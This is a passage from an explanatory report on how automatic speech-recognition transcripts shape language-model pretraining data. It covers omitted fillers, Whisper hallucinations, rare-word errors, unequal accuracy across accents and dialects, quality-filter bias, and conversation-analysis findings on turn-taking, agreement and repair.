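Many of the missing words are fillers and false starts. Beck's annotators kept these, writing "#um" for a filled pause and "he~ hello" for a word the speaker broke off and restarted. Recognizers usually leave them out. *UMAI* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR wrote 713 fillers for recordings that contain 3,072, so it omitted at least three quarters of them. As a possible explanation, *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) hypothesizes that a recognizer that predicts each word partly from the preceding text should be better at writing what the speaker intended than what the speaker actually said, including repetitions.

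Speech recognition mostly preserves the conversational grammar described earlier, since contractions, pronouns and phrases such as "I think" are ordinary words. It removes signs of effort such as fillers, repetitions and self-corrections, so "It was, um, it was Mon– no, Tuesday" may come out as "It was Tuesday". Speakers in the resulting training text will tend to sound surer and better organized than they were.

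Plain text doesn't record pauses or intonation. "Yes" after three seconds of silence often means something different from an immediate "yes", and "you told her" can be a question, an accusation or a report. In the formula, several kinds of s lead to the same t, and their probabilities are added together. Whisper can mark the start and end of each caption to the nearest 20 milliseconds, so its full output keeps some evidence of a long pause, but this is lost when a developer keeps only the words.

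Speakers don't pronounce commas or question marks, so a recognizer has to infer them from tone and wording. *Earnings25* (2026) reports that on company earnings calls, the medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 14.4 percent when capitals and punctuation counted and 8.6 percent when they didn't. Many of these discrepancies must be harmless, because careful human transcribers also disagree about commas. A missing question mark is more serious because it can turn a question into a claim.

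Overlapping talk causes further losses. Ngo and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on the same meetings recorded with two kinds of microphone. Its WER was 16.0 percent with headsets, which pick up mainly one person, and 34.2 percent with a distant microphone, which picks up everyone. Echo and distance explain part of the gap. But when two people speak at once, a recognizer that outputs a single stream of words has to omit one person's words or splice the two together. A listener's quiet "yeah" during someone else's sentence is probably among the first words lost.

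The stream usually doesn't show who is speaking. Whisper was deliberately trained to leave this out. Many of its training transcripts included speakers' names, and Radford and colleagues noticed that early versions of the model inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong. They fixed this by training the model a little longer on transcripts without speaker labels. In the invented exchange below, two friends talk about a restaurant and each speaks twice.

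> I've never liked that place. Oh, I love it, we go every month. It's so expensive, though. It is, yeah.

Without speaker labels, this reads as one person who dislikes the restaurant, loves it, complains about the price and then agrees with the complaint. The last remark was a small concession to a friend, but now it looks like the speaker confirming their own opinion. A base model predicts the next sentence partly from what the writer seems to believe, and text like this weakens that connection. A capable model could identify many of the speaker changes, because words such as "oh" and "yeah" often open a reply. The risk of mistaking two speakers for one is greater in long discussions, where people with different views may speak in similar ways. The effect of such mistakes on a trained model is an inference.

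### Words that nobody said

Recognizers also produce text that has no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed everything twice and looked for passages that differed, because invented text tended to change from one run to the next. After checking by hand, they found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

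The researchers judged 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful because the additions, for example, described violence or made up names, relationships or illnesses. In another group, the invented text sounded like an online video, as when "Thank you for watching!" was added to the end of one person's retelling of Cinderella. Invented text was somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7 percent, against 1.2 percent for the others) and was more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence.

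By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Its inventions varied between runs, so a few would have disappeared by chance. But in the spring, 312 of the 374 transcripts of these recordings had contained one, so most of the improvement must be real. The team also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no inventions, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

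Newer recognizers from other companies have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing whispered speech, tested several on recordings of noise, for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2 percent of the recordings and FunASR for 29.3 percent. The paper's own system did so for 4.5 percent.

Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month, according to Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. When Zolkepli ran this version on audio without speech, it output words for 61.9 percent of 42 clips of near-silence, 97 percent of 600 clips of music and 89.9 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3 percent for the same version, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper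 Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9 percent. These tests used different sounds, and the definition of a hallucination can also differ. If a lone full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's rate is 100 percent for all three kinds of audio.

Zolkepli's explanation follows from Whisper's design. When the sound provides little evidence, the part that writes the text produces whatever is likely in general, which for a system trained on online video is often a sign-off. The GDELT Project, which transcribes television archives, describes an extreme case in *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models*. When Whisper's first large version transcribed a 2011 Amharic news broadcast from Ethiopian television, the transcript included some forty requests over twenty minutes to subscribe to "my channel".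 Large-v3 did much the same with other stock phrases. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) calls such repetition looping, and lists the most common inventions for developers to use as a filter.

Several methods now partly prevent these inventions. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced inventions on non-speech audio by more than 80 percent with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activations while it ran, which lowered the rate they had measured from 86.9 percent to 27.3 percent. Training a recognizer on silence alone can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper output words for only 16.7 percent of the near-silent clips, but it recovered just 41 percent of the test phrases that someone had really spoken, compared with 70 percent for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore added recordings of a synthetic voice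 saying the stock phrases. The best resulting model output words for 2.4 percent of the near-silent clips and recovered 83 percent of the phrases.

The amount of invented text in a training set depends mainly on whether the developer first removes stretches without speech. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for two signs of invented text, a long run of one repeated token and words where a separate detector found no voice. These signs appeared in 54.7 percent of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and YouTube videos are already cut to the speech. Downloaded captions can be much worse. When Ngo and colleagues discarded every transcript in which a line repeats the one before it, they lost 39.9 percent of their data, and the WER of the small recognizer they trained fell from 37.2 to 22.7 percent.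 Some repeats come from song choruses rather than loops.

A recognizer can also pass its faults on to systems trained on its transcripts. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and several other systems on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the bad ones. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples that could teach the new system to output nothing. Hy ASR 3.0's developers had several recognizers transcribe each recording and combined the results by voting, which should eliminate mistakes that only one system makes but not those they share. They also rewarded the model for fluent transcripts, which could make its remaining errors harder to spot.

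### Why rare words suffer most

A recognizer has to combine how well each candidate word fits the sound with how likely the word is in the first place. Suppose a recording fits "Anil" five times as well as "Neil", but "Neil" is fifty times as common in the text the recognizer learned from. The odds are then ten to one in favor of "Neil". Current systems don't usually calculate this as a separate step, but their training leads them to much the same compromise, which works well for common words and badly for unusual names, new product names and technical terms.

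A low overall word error rate (WER) can hide frequent errors in names and terms, as *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) points out. If names and terms make up 5 percent of the words, a recognizer that gets 40 percent of them and 3 percent of the other words wrong still has a WER under 5 percent. In the meeting transcripts that *OSynth* (2026) analyzed, mistakes in names, numbers and specialist terms accounted for about two thirds of the differences from the correct text.

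*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports that recognizers built on large language models do noticeably better on names than older ones because they encode more names. But they still confuse words that sound alike. The Hy ASR report tests such words in sentences that contain enough information to identify the right one, and Hy ASR 3.0, which scored best, recovered only 62 percent of them.

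A transcript can have every word right and still lose information about mathematics and code. "X squared plus one over two" could be x² + 1/2 or (x² + 1)/2, and the transcript omits the pause that would have shown which. Programmers explaining code on screen seldom read it aloud; they say things like "then we pass this in here". When they do say a name, such as "user ID", the transcript doesn't show whether the program contains user_id or userID. Transcripts of programming tutorials should therefore be a decent source of explanations but a poor source of code.

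Transcripts are least reliable on rare names and terms, which also drive a disproportionate share of a model's learning. A model learns little from a word it could already predict. In pretraining, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so in base 2 a word with a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits. Transcription errors should do little damage on subjects that people also write about, because the correct form will appear elsewhere in the training data. For things that people discuss only aloud, such as a small firm's procedures or a village's history, there may be no correct version to learn from.

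### Noisy text in pretraining

Some noise in training data can help a model. Engineers often corrupt training examples on purpose to teach a model to use the whole context and not just one clue, and a model that has read many flawed transcripts might cope better with dictated questions or typing mistakes. Controlled experiments suggest that random noise, at least, does fairly little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained several copies of GPT-2, a small early model, on web text with up to 20 percent random tokens. With 5 percent noise, the loss (the average penalty per token) on clean text rose by only 0.2 percent, and with 20 percent noise by about 1 percent. The models trained on noisy text had a lower loss on scientific papers and Wikipedia than the one trained on clean text, and did about as well on four text-classification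 tests.

Noise with more of a pattern gave less reassuring results. When Ru's team drew the noise from a narrower range of tokens, average accuracy on the classification tests fell from 71.2 to 69.8 percent with a simple classifier on top of the model, though not with a more flexible one. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained larger models, with up to 5.2 billion parameters, and scattered noise tokens through the text. Some runs failed, with a loss that rose and stayed high. Failure was more likely when the noise came from only a few distinct tokens and when the model had many layers. In the worst case, a 35-layer model failed in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise. Whisper's loops also repeat a few tokens, but they are easy to predict, unlike Zhang's noise, so they may not have this effect.

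Models may also learn the noise itself. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, suspect that models use earlier corrupted tokens to predict later ones. A brief warm-up on structured artificial sequences reduced this. With 15 percent noise, a one-billion-parameter model that had the warm-up needed 49 percent less text to match one without it.

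None of these experiments used the errors of a speech recognizer, which, unlike random tokens, form plausible sentences and often repeat the same mistakes. Krestnikov (2026) studied a closer parallel in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in some training sets and all followed a single false rule in others. Krestnikov then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

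A model of 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 59 percent of the time after training on random mistakes, but 49 percent after training on the false rule, which amounts to no preference for the truth. When the models wrote out answers, 53 percent were correct after training on random mistakes and 36 percent after training on the rule. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was between 54 and 57 percent for random mistakes and about 50 percent for the rule. It fell to around 44 percent when a digit in the problem determined which mistake would appear, which made the mistake predictable. The experiments used artificial mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, and even with random mistakes the preference for the truth was modest.

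The results suggest that scattered mistakes in transcripts would partly average out, provided that the correct version is also common. If a recognizer writes "Anil" correctly half the time and otherwise produces "Neil", "a nil" or "anneal", the right name is still the most frequent form. If it always writes "Neil", the transcripts contain nothing to correct the error. Most of the changes described above are systematic in this way. Recognizers omit far more fillers than they insert, replace rare words with common ones, and transcribe silence as the same few sign-offs.

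A systematic error can be fairly harmless if the model learns where it tends to occur. A base model that has learned that "Thanks for watching" occurs mostly at the ends of transcripts will seldom produce it in the middle of an essay. A wrong drug name in a transcribed medical lecture is more dangerous, because the sentence around it looks like any other statement about a drug, and the model may repeat the mistake wherever the subject comes up.

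## Whose speech is recorded and whose is transcribed accurately

Speech recognizers are much less accurate for some speakers than for others. One that gets 95 percent of words right overall may fail badly on a Glaswegian, a toddler or someone with slurred speech. Such people appear in a training set only if somebody records them and publishes the recording, a recognizer transcribes their speech adequately, and the transcript passes the developer's quality filter. The losses multiply, so a group that loses half of its material at each of these three stages keeps an eighth of it.

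### Who gets recorded

The most detailed figures are for American podcasts. In a study of the 100 most popular podcasts of 2024 from the University of Southern California's Annenberg communication school, men made up 64 percent of the hosts and 73 percent of the guests, and 77 percent of the hosts were white. On podcasts without a woman host, 82 percent of guests were men, compared with 55 percent on those with at least one.

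Men also outnumber women among ordinary podcasters. In a survey of 5,034 American adults, Sounds Profitable's *The Creators* (2025) found that 15 percent of men who had ever listened to a podcast were making one, compared with 8 percent of women. White listeners were the least likely to make podcasts, at 9 percent, followed by Asian listeners at 12 percent, Black listeners at 16 percent and Hispanic listeners at 18 percent. If listeners have roughly the same ethnic makeup as American adults, about half of all podcasters are white. A developer who transcribes only popular shows would therefore get a whiter set of speakers than one who transcribes everything. Either set would include few older people, since only 4 percent of listeners aged 55 and over make podcasts.

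The share of women also varies by subject. Women are 53 percent of the hosts of popular true-crime podcasts but under 8 percent in business and technology, so scoring transcripts for knowledge density, as Xiaomi does, could raise the share of men. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) covers 1.1 million English-language episodes from May and June 2020. The largest category was religion. The vast majority of its episodes were Christian sermons, and most Christian clergy are men.

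German talk shows have a similar skew. *Speaker Mining* (2026) identified 8,287 guests on public broadcasters' talk shows. Men were 62 percent of the guests whose gender was known and made 66 percent of the appearances. The gap narrowed from 2006 until about 2020 and then stopped narrowing. The gender data came from Wikidata, which covers women less well, but men would still have at least half of the appearances if every guest of unknown gender were a woman.

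YouTube has far more speech than podcasts do, but comparable figures for its creators are lacking. The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Gender of Podcast Hosts* reports that, among the top 100 podcasts, 63 percent of those with only male hosts included video, compared with 45 percent of those with at least one female host. Podcasts collected from YouTube may therefore have an even larger share of male speakers than those collected from audio feeds.

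There is no census of web authors either, but surveys cover two sites that matter a great deal to language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that women are 9 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors and men are 67 percent of Reddit's American users. Podcasts are about as male as Reddit and much less male than Wikipedia, so adding them to a training set would probably repeat the web's gender skew without making it worse.

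Transcribed speech could better represent people who talk a lot but publish little, such as many older people and people who left school early. They seldom host podcasts, but they phone radio stations, speak at council meetings and give oral-history interviews. But most of what they say is private, and a developer would need their consent to use it.

### Recognition errors by group

The best-known evidence of unequal recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender.

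| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five services | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (best) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (worst) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, average | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average | 30% | 17% |
| Share of clips with an error rate above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

The last row matters most for training data, because a developer may throw such clips away. Error rates were higher for speakers who used more features of African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their error rates were close to those of white Californians. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the team attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sound rather than the part that predicts words.

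Recognizers have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine of them in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), using recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate recognizer, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, got 8.5 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. That ratio is larger than in 2020, but the difference in percentage points is much smaller. The difference in points matters more for training text, because a transcript with 8.5 percent errors is still usable. With Whisper large-v3 the rates were 10.2 and 9.4 percent, too close to show a clear difference. Recognizers built on large language models had no worse racial gaps than the others, although language models learn mostly from standard written English.

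Speech read aloud is an easy test for transcription systems. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of conversations during home nursing visits, in which Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined how two features of the dialect cause speech recognition errors in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a recognizer made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

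Progress on accents is also uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English, most of it from people who had learned English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of them. On one accent, a new system's error rate was 65 points higher than its predecessor's. Choosing the worst accent in each set exaggerates the typical gap. Developers may miss such failures because they rarely test for them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent.

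Speech recognition can be less accurate for native speakers than for second-language speakers. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 690 hours of spontaneous speech from YouTube, transcribed by human annotators. The best of 15 systems had an error rate of 7.0 percent on Indian English and 23.7 percent on Scottish English. Results for a given accent also depend on the recordings. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 7.9 percent on this Indian English, but 19.0 percent when Ginjala's team tested it on Indian-accented volunteers reading single sentences. Half of the errors in that test were words Whisper inserted, many of them in loops. It rarely did this with American or Canadian accents.

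*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that working-age adults dominate the recordings that developers use to train and test speech recognizers. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites error rates of 30 to 37 percent for adults and 21 to 111 percent for children in recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, with the highest rates for the youngest children. (A rate can exceed 100 percent if the software inserts many words that nobody said.) Among older adults reading commands to a voice assistant, the error rate was 22 percent for healthy people and 27 percent for those with mild cognitive impairment, according to a study cited in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026).

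The gaps are smaller when a model processes audio directly and only has to answer a question. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8 percent of questions spoken in a general American accent and 88.1 percent of those spoken in a Mandarin accent, and accuracy differed by 3.2 points between age groups. A training transcript has to get every word right, so a model's ability to grasp the gist helps less.

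Speech impairments cause the worst transcription failures. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, in which damage to the nervous system weakens control of the speech muscles. The leading services had error rates of 1 to 2 percent for mild cases, but every service exceeded 51 percent for severe ones. The sample had only eight speakers, four of them severe cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

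### Languages with little written text

Speech might add most in languages that people speak every day but seldom write. At the English rate of 9,000 words an hour, a radio station that broadcasts ten hours of talk a day would produce about 33 million words a year. That is probably more than many of the smaller editions of Wikipedia contain. The GDELT Project works with an archive of millions of hours of television news in more than 150 languages.

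Downloading captions from YouTube captures little of this variety. For *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) collected more than 500,000 hours of openly licensed video and searched for less prominent languages, but English was still the most common, followed by Spanish and Russian. Subtitles supplied by uploaders covered 140 languages but only 86,400 hours, while YouTube's automatic captions covered 336,000 hours in at most 20 languages.

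A developer could instead run speech recognition on the audio. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. It gets fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in about 90 percent of the languages with at least ten hours of transcribed training speech. Another 549 languages have less than ten hours.

These results may not carry over to ordinary talk. Li and colleagues note that two earlier collections, covering about 700 and 1,100 languages, came from religious material, and people reading scripture aloud speak more clearly and formally than people chatting. Tu's team measured Whisper large-v3's error rate at 11 percent on recordings of Egyptians reading aloud and 70 percent on spontaneous Egyptian talk from YouTube. The difference is partly because people usually read in standard Arabic and talk in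 dialect. The table gives more results on spontaneous speech.

| Variety | Best system tested | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Malay | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Syrian Arabic | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 37.1% | 69.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Cantonese | 6.1% of characters | 39.8% of characters |
| Gan Chinese | 43.2% of characters | 66.1% of characters |

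Tens of millions of people speak Moroccan Arabic, yet even the best system got about half the words wrong. A language model trained on such transcripts would learn many errors, and there is little correct Moroccan Arabic text elsewhere to outweigh them. The choice of recognizer also makes a large difference. A developer who used Whisper for everything would get poor Cantonese text from recordings that another system transcribes well. For the smallest languages, paying people to transcribe a few hundred hours may be more useful than transcribing a whole archive automatically.

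### Quality filters and dialect

A typical quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish admired text, such as books and Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. It scores each new document by its resemblance to the admired text. A transcript full of "I think", contractions and short clauses has little in common with an encyclopedia, so it may score low even if it is accurate and informative. Dialect grammar can lower the score further because it is rare in edited prose.

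In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American English appears in 12 open training sets. Software classed between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents as being in the dialect, and only 0.0009 percent in a version restricted to educational pages. Even these figures may be too high, because native speakers found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

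The team then ran 16 filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove pages in African American English than pages in mainstream English. But two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a filter that learns from edited prose doesn't always put dialect at a disadvantage.

Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of interviews in African American English than to song lyrics and tweets in the dialect, so transcribed conversation may be one of the better ways to get dialect past a filter. However, people had made those transcripts by hand, and the team had merged short consecutive turns by the same speaker. Automatic transcripts with missing punctuation and garbled names would probably score lower.

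To see how the losses combine, suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 hours of recordings. The developer discards passages with an error rate above 50 percent and then applies a quality filter. The losses at the first step match the 2020 results for white and Black speakers, but the filter's pass rates are invented, so the outcome is only illustrative.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
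| Recorded | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Error rate of 50% or less (98.4% and 77% pass) | 9,840 hours | 7,700 hours |
| Quality filter (60% and 40% pass) | 5,904 hours | 3,080 hours |
| Share of the final text | 66% | 34% |

If group B's speech had made up 20 percent of the recordings, it would have made up 12 percent of the text. In practice, a developer has no correct transcripts to compare with and must estimate the error rate, for example by measuring how much two recognizers disagree, and this estimate introduces further errors.

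The shares also understate how much dialect is lost. Errors rise as speakers use more dialect features, so the passages kept from group B will tend to be those in which people spoke most like group A. A developer who checks only how many hours remain from each group would miss this.

### Dialect prejudice in models

Better coverage should help a model understand more people, but it is less clear that it would make the model judge them more favorably. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted an experiment in which listeners judge the same speaker in two accents. It gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard English, many of them with the same meaning, and asked what each text's speaker was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The models linked African American English with more negative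 traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials they more often convicted its speakers and sentenced them to death.

When a prompt did mention that someone was Black, the models were much more positive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training had taught them to avoid open prejudice, but the associations with dialect remained.

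Later studies found the same kind of prejudice in newer models and other dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested models including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English translation. The bias grew when a model compared the two versions directly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked models for housing-related judgments and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. They concluded that the bias depends on both the racial identity and the prestige that people associate with a variety.

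One reason to expect transcribed speech to help is that much of the dialect text in current training sets represents the dialect poorly. Native speakers working with Deas and colleagues examined texts with features of African American English in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and judged that 51 percent were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. About a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, and at least 12 percent of the documents that software had classified as being in the dialect overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. A model also trained on transcripts of thousands of hours of people discussing their jobs, children and churches in the same dialect would have more ordinary things to associate with it.

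But a model also learns from what other people say about a dialect's speakers, and adding more text by those speakers doesn't undo that. Hofmann's team found that larger models were better at predicting African American English but showed stronger covert prejudice against its speakers. Recorded talk would also add more unkind remarks, since people mock accents in conversation that they might not mock in print.

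Speech recognition could further skew the training data toward remarks about how people speak and away from examples of their speech. A transcript keeps a remark about someone's accent but loses the accent itself, because the recognizer writes "test" whether or not the speaker pronounced the last consonant. It may also lose dialect grammar. Koenecke's team found that GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability to "he a pastor" than to "he's a pastor", and a recognizer with similar probabilities may add the verb. The speaker's stories and opinions would then reach the training set in standard English. The model would learn more about people's lives, but its associations with their dialect would change little.

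None of these studies varied the amount of dialect speech in pretraining, so its effect on prejudice is unknown. The results on model size suggest that quantity alone would do little. Accurate transcripts of people talking about ordinary matters seem more promising, particularly if they replace imitations and lyrics rather than add to them, but preference training might undo some of the benefit. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that reward models, which rate an assistant's answers during this stage, often give higher scores to mainstream English than to African American English and are about 4 percent less accurate on the dialect.

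## How conversation handles agreement, doubt and misunderstanding

Speakers of different dialects and languages manage conversation in much the same way. They take turns, soften their disagreements, ask again when they miss something and show each other that they are following. Conversation analysts have described these habits closely, using detailed transcripts of recorded everyday talk, and psychologists have timed and counted many of them. Someone writing an article for strangers needs hardly any of these habits, so a model trained mostly on web prose has seen relatively few examples.

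### Turn-taking

Nobody decides in advance who will speak in a conversation or for how long. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people take turns anyway. They build each turn from units such as a clause, a phrase or a single word. Whenever a unit could be complete, three rules apply in order. If the speaker has chosen someone, by name or with a look, that person should talk next. Otherwise anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody does, the speaker may go on.

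Suppose Ana tells two friends, "I'm cooking on Sunday. Dev, do you still not eat meat?" and Dev answers, "Mostly, yeah." Either friend could have spoken after "Sunday", but neither did, so Ana continued. Her question then made it Dev's turn to speak.

These changes of speaker are very fast. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a comparison of ten languages in which replies to yes-or-no questions began 208 milliseconds after the question on average, ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Preparing even one word takes at least about 600 milliseconds, so Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that listeners must predict how a turn will end and start planning their reply before the turn is over. They also estimate that a person takes about 1,200 turns a day, adding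 up to two or three hours of speech. That works out to an average of six to nine seconds, or roughly 15 to 23 words, per turn.

A plain transcript loses the timing of speech but keeps the order and length of the turns if it has speaker labels. A language model could learn from these where a turn is likely to end. TurnGPT, a system based on GPT-2, predicts changes of speaker from the words. More conversation in pretraining would also show a model many more replies of one or two sentences, although post-training strongly influences the length of an assistant's answers.

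### The preference for agreement

In conversation analysis, the "preferred" reply to an opinion, offer or request is the one it is set up to receive, whatever the speakers privately want. The sociologist Anita Pomerantz showed in 1984 that agreement with an opinion usually comes quickly and plainly, while disagreement comes late and softened. If Ana says "That was a great film" and Dev agrees, he might say "Yeah, brilliant" at once. If he disagrees, he is more likely to pause and say, "Well, yeah, the start was good, but I thought it dragged a bit." An exception is self-criticism such as "I'm hopeless at this", where agreeing is the awkward reply.

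*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) timed 195 replies to offers, requests, invitations and the like in recorded phone calls. The preferred reply, such as an acceptance, made up 63 percent, and only a quarter of the others were a plain "no", according to *Never Say No* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015). Delay was a weaker sign of refusal than earlier work had suggested. Most acceptances and refusals came after similar gaps. Refusals clearly outnumbered acceptances only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more, where they made up about two thirds of replies. "Yes, but" replies were also more common after longer gaps, even when the person went on to accept.

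Listeners still notice the delay. Bögels and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 32 people as they heard requests and invitations from Dutch phone calls, each followed by a "yes" or a "no" from elsewhere in the recordings. When the answer came after 300 milliseconds, "no" produced a stronger response than "yes", of a kind associated with unexpected words. The difference was gone when the answer came after a second.

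Transcription removes the delay but keeps "well" and "yeah, but", so a reader can still recognize most refusals and disagreements. More is lost when the answer contains no such words. Bögels and colleagues cite a 2013 Toronto council meeting where a member asked Mayor Rob Ford whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds and then said, "Yes I have." News reports emphasized the silence, but in an ordinary transcript he seems to answer readily.

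The first word of a reply may push a model trained on such replies towards agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that people agree 63 percent of the time, and that "yeah" opens 90 percent of agreements and 50 percent of disagreements. Three quarters of the replies that start with "yeah" are then agreements. A model that picks each word at random according to these probabilities would still agree 63 percent of the time, but one that always picks the most likely next word would say "yeah" and then agree every time. This agreement is sycophancy only if the facts or good judgment support a different reply.

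Some recorded speech is less accommodating. Levinson and Torreira distinguish conversation from lectures, press conferences and classrooms, which have their own rules about who speaks. In debates, hearings, call-in shows and many political interviews, people are expected to challenge each other, and the question to Ford was hardly softened. A training set built from public affairs programs could therefore contain a lot of blunt disagreement, though Hansard, the parliamentary record, already supplies some in writing. Much of this disagreement would come from people whose role is to challenge others, and a model might not carry the habit over to the role of a helpful assistant.

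### Repair

Repair is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. If Ana says "Ask Sam about the keys" and Dev knows two Sams, he can say "Which Sam?", and Ana can answer "Sam from the gym." Dev could also say "Huh?", which doesn't show what the problem is, or "Sam from the gym?", which offers a guess that Ana only has to confirm.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found these three kinds of request in all 12 languages it studied, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends, the researchers counted 2,053 requests, or one every 1.4 minutes. At the usual English speaking rate, that is about one every 210 words. People tended to choose the most specific request they could, and nearly half of the requests repeated part of what the other person had said.

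A model could learn useful habits from the specific requests, because the words usually show what was unclear. Open requests such as "Huh?" are poor examples to learn from. Without noise or distraction, the estimated chance that a request would be open was 39 percent. It rose to between 76 and 78 percent when there was noise, people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. Transcripts don't show these conditions, so the training data would often include someone asking for a repetition after a clear sentence.

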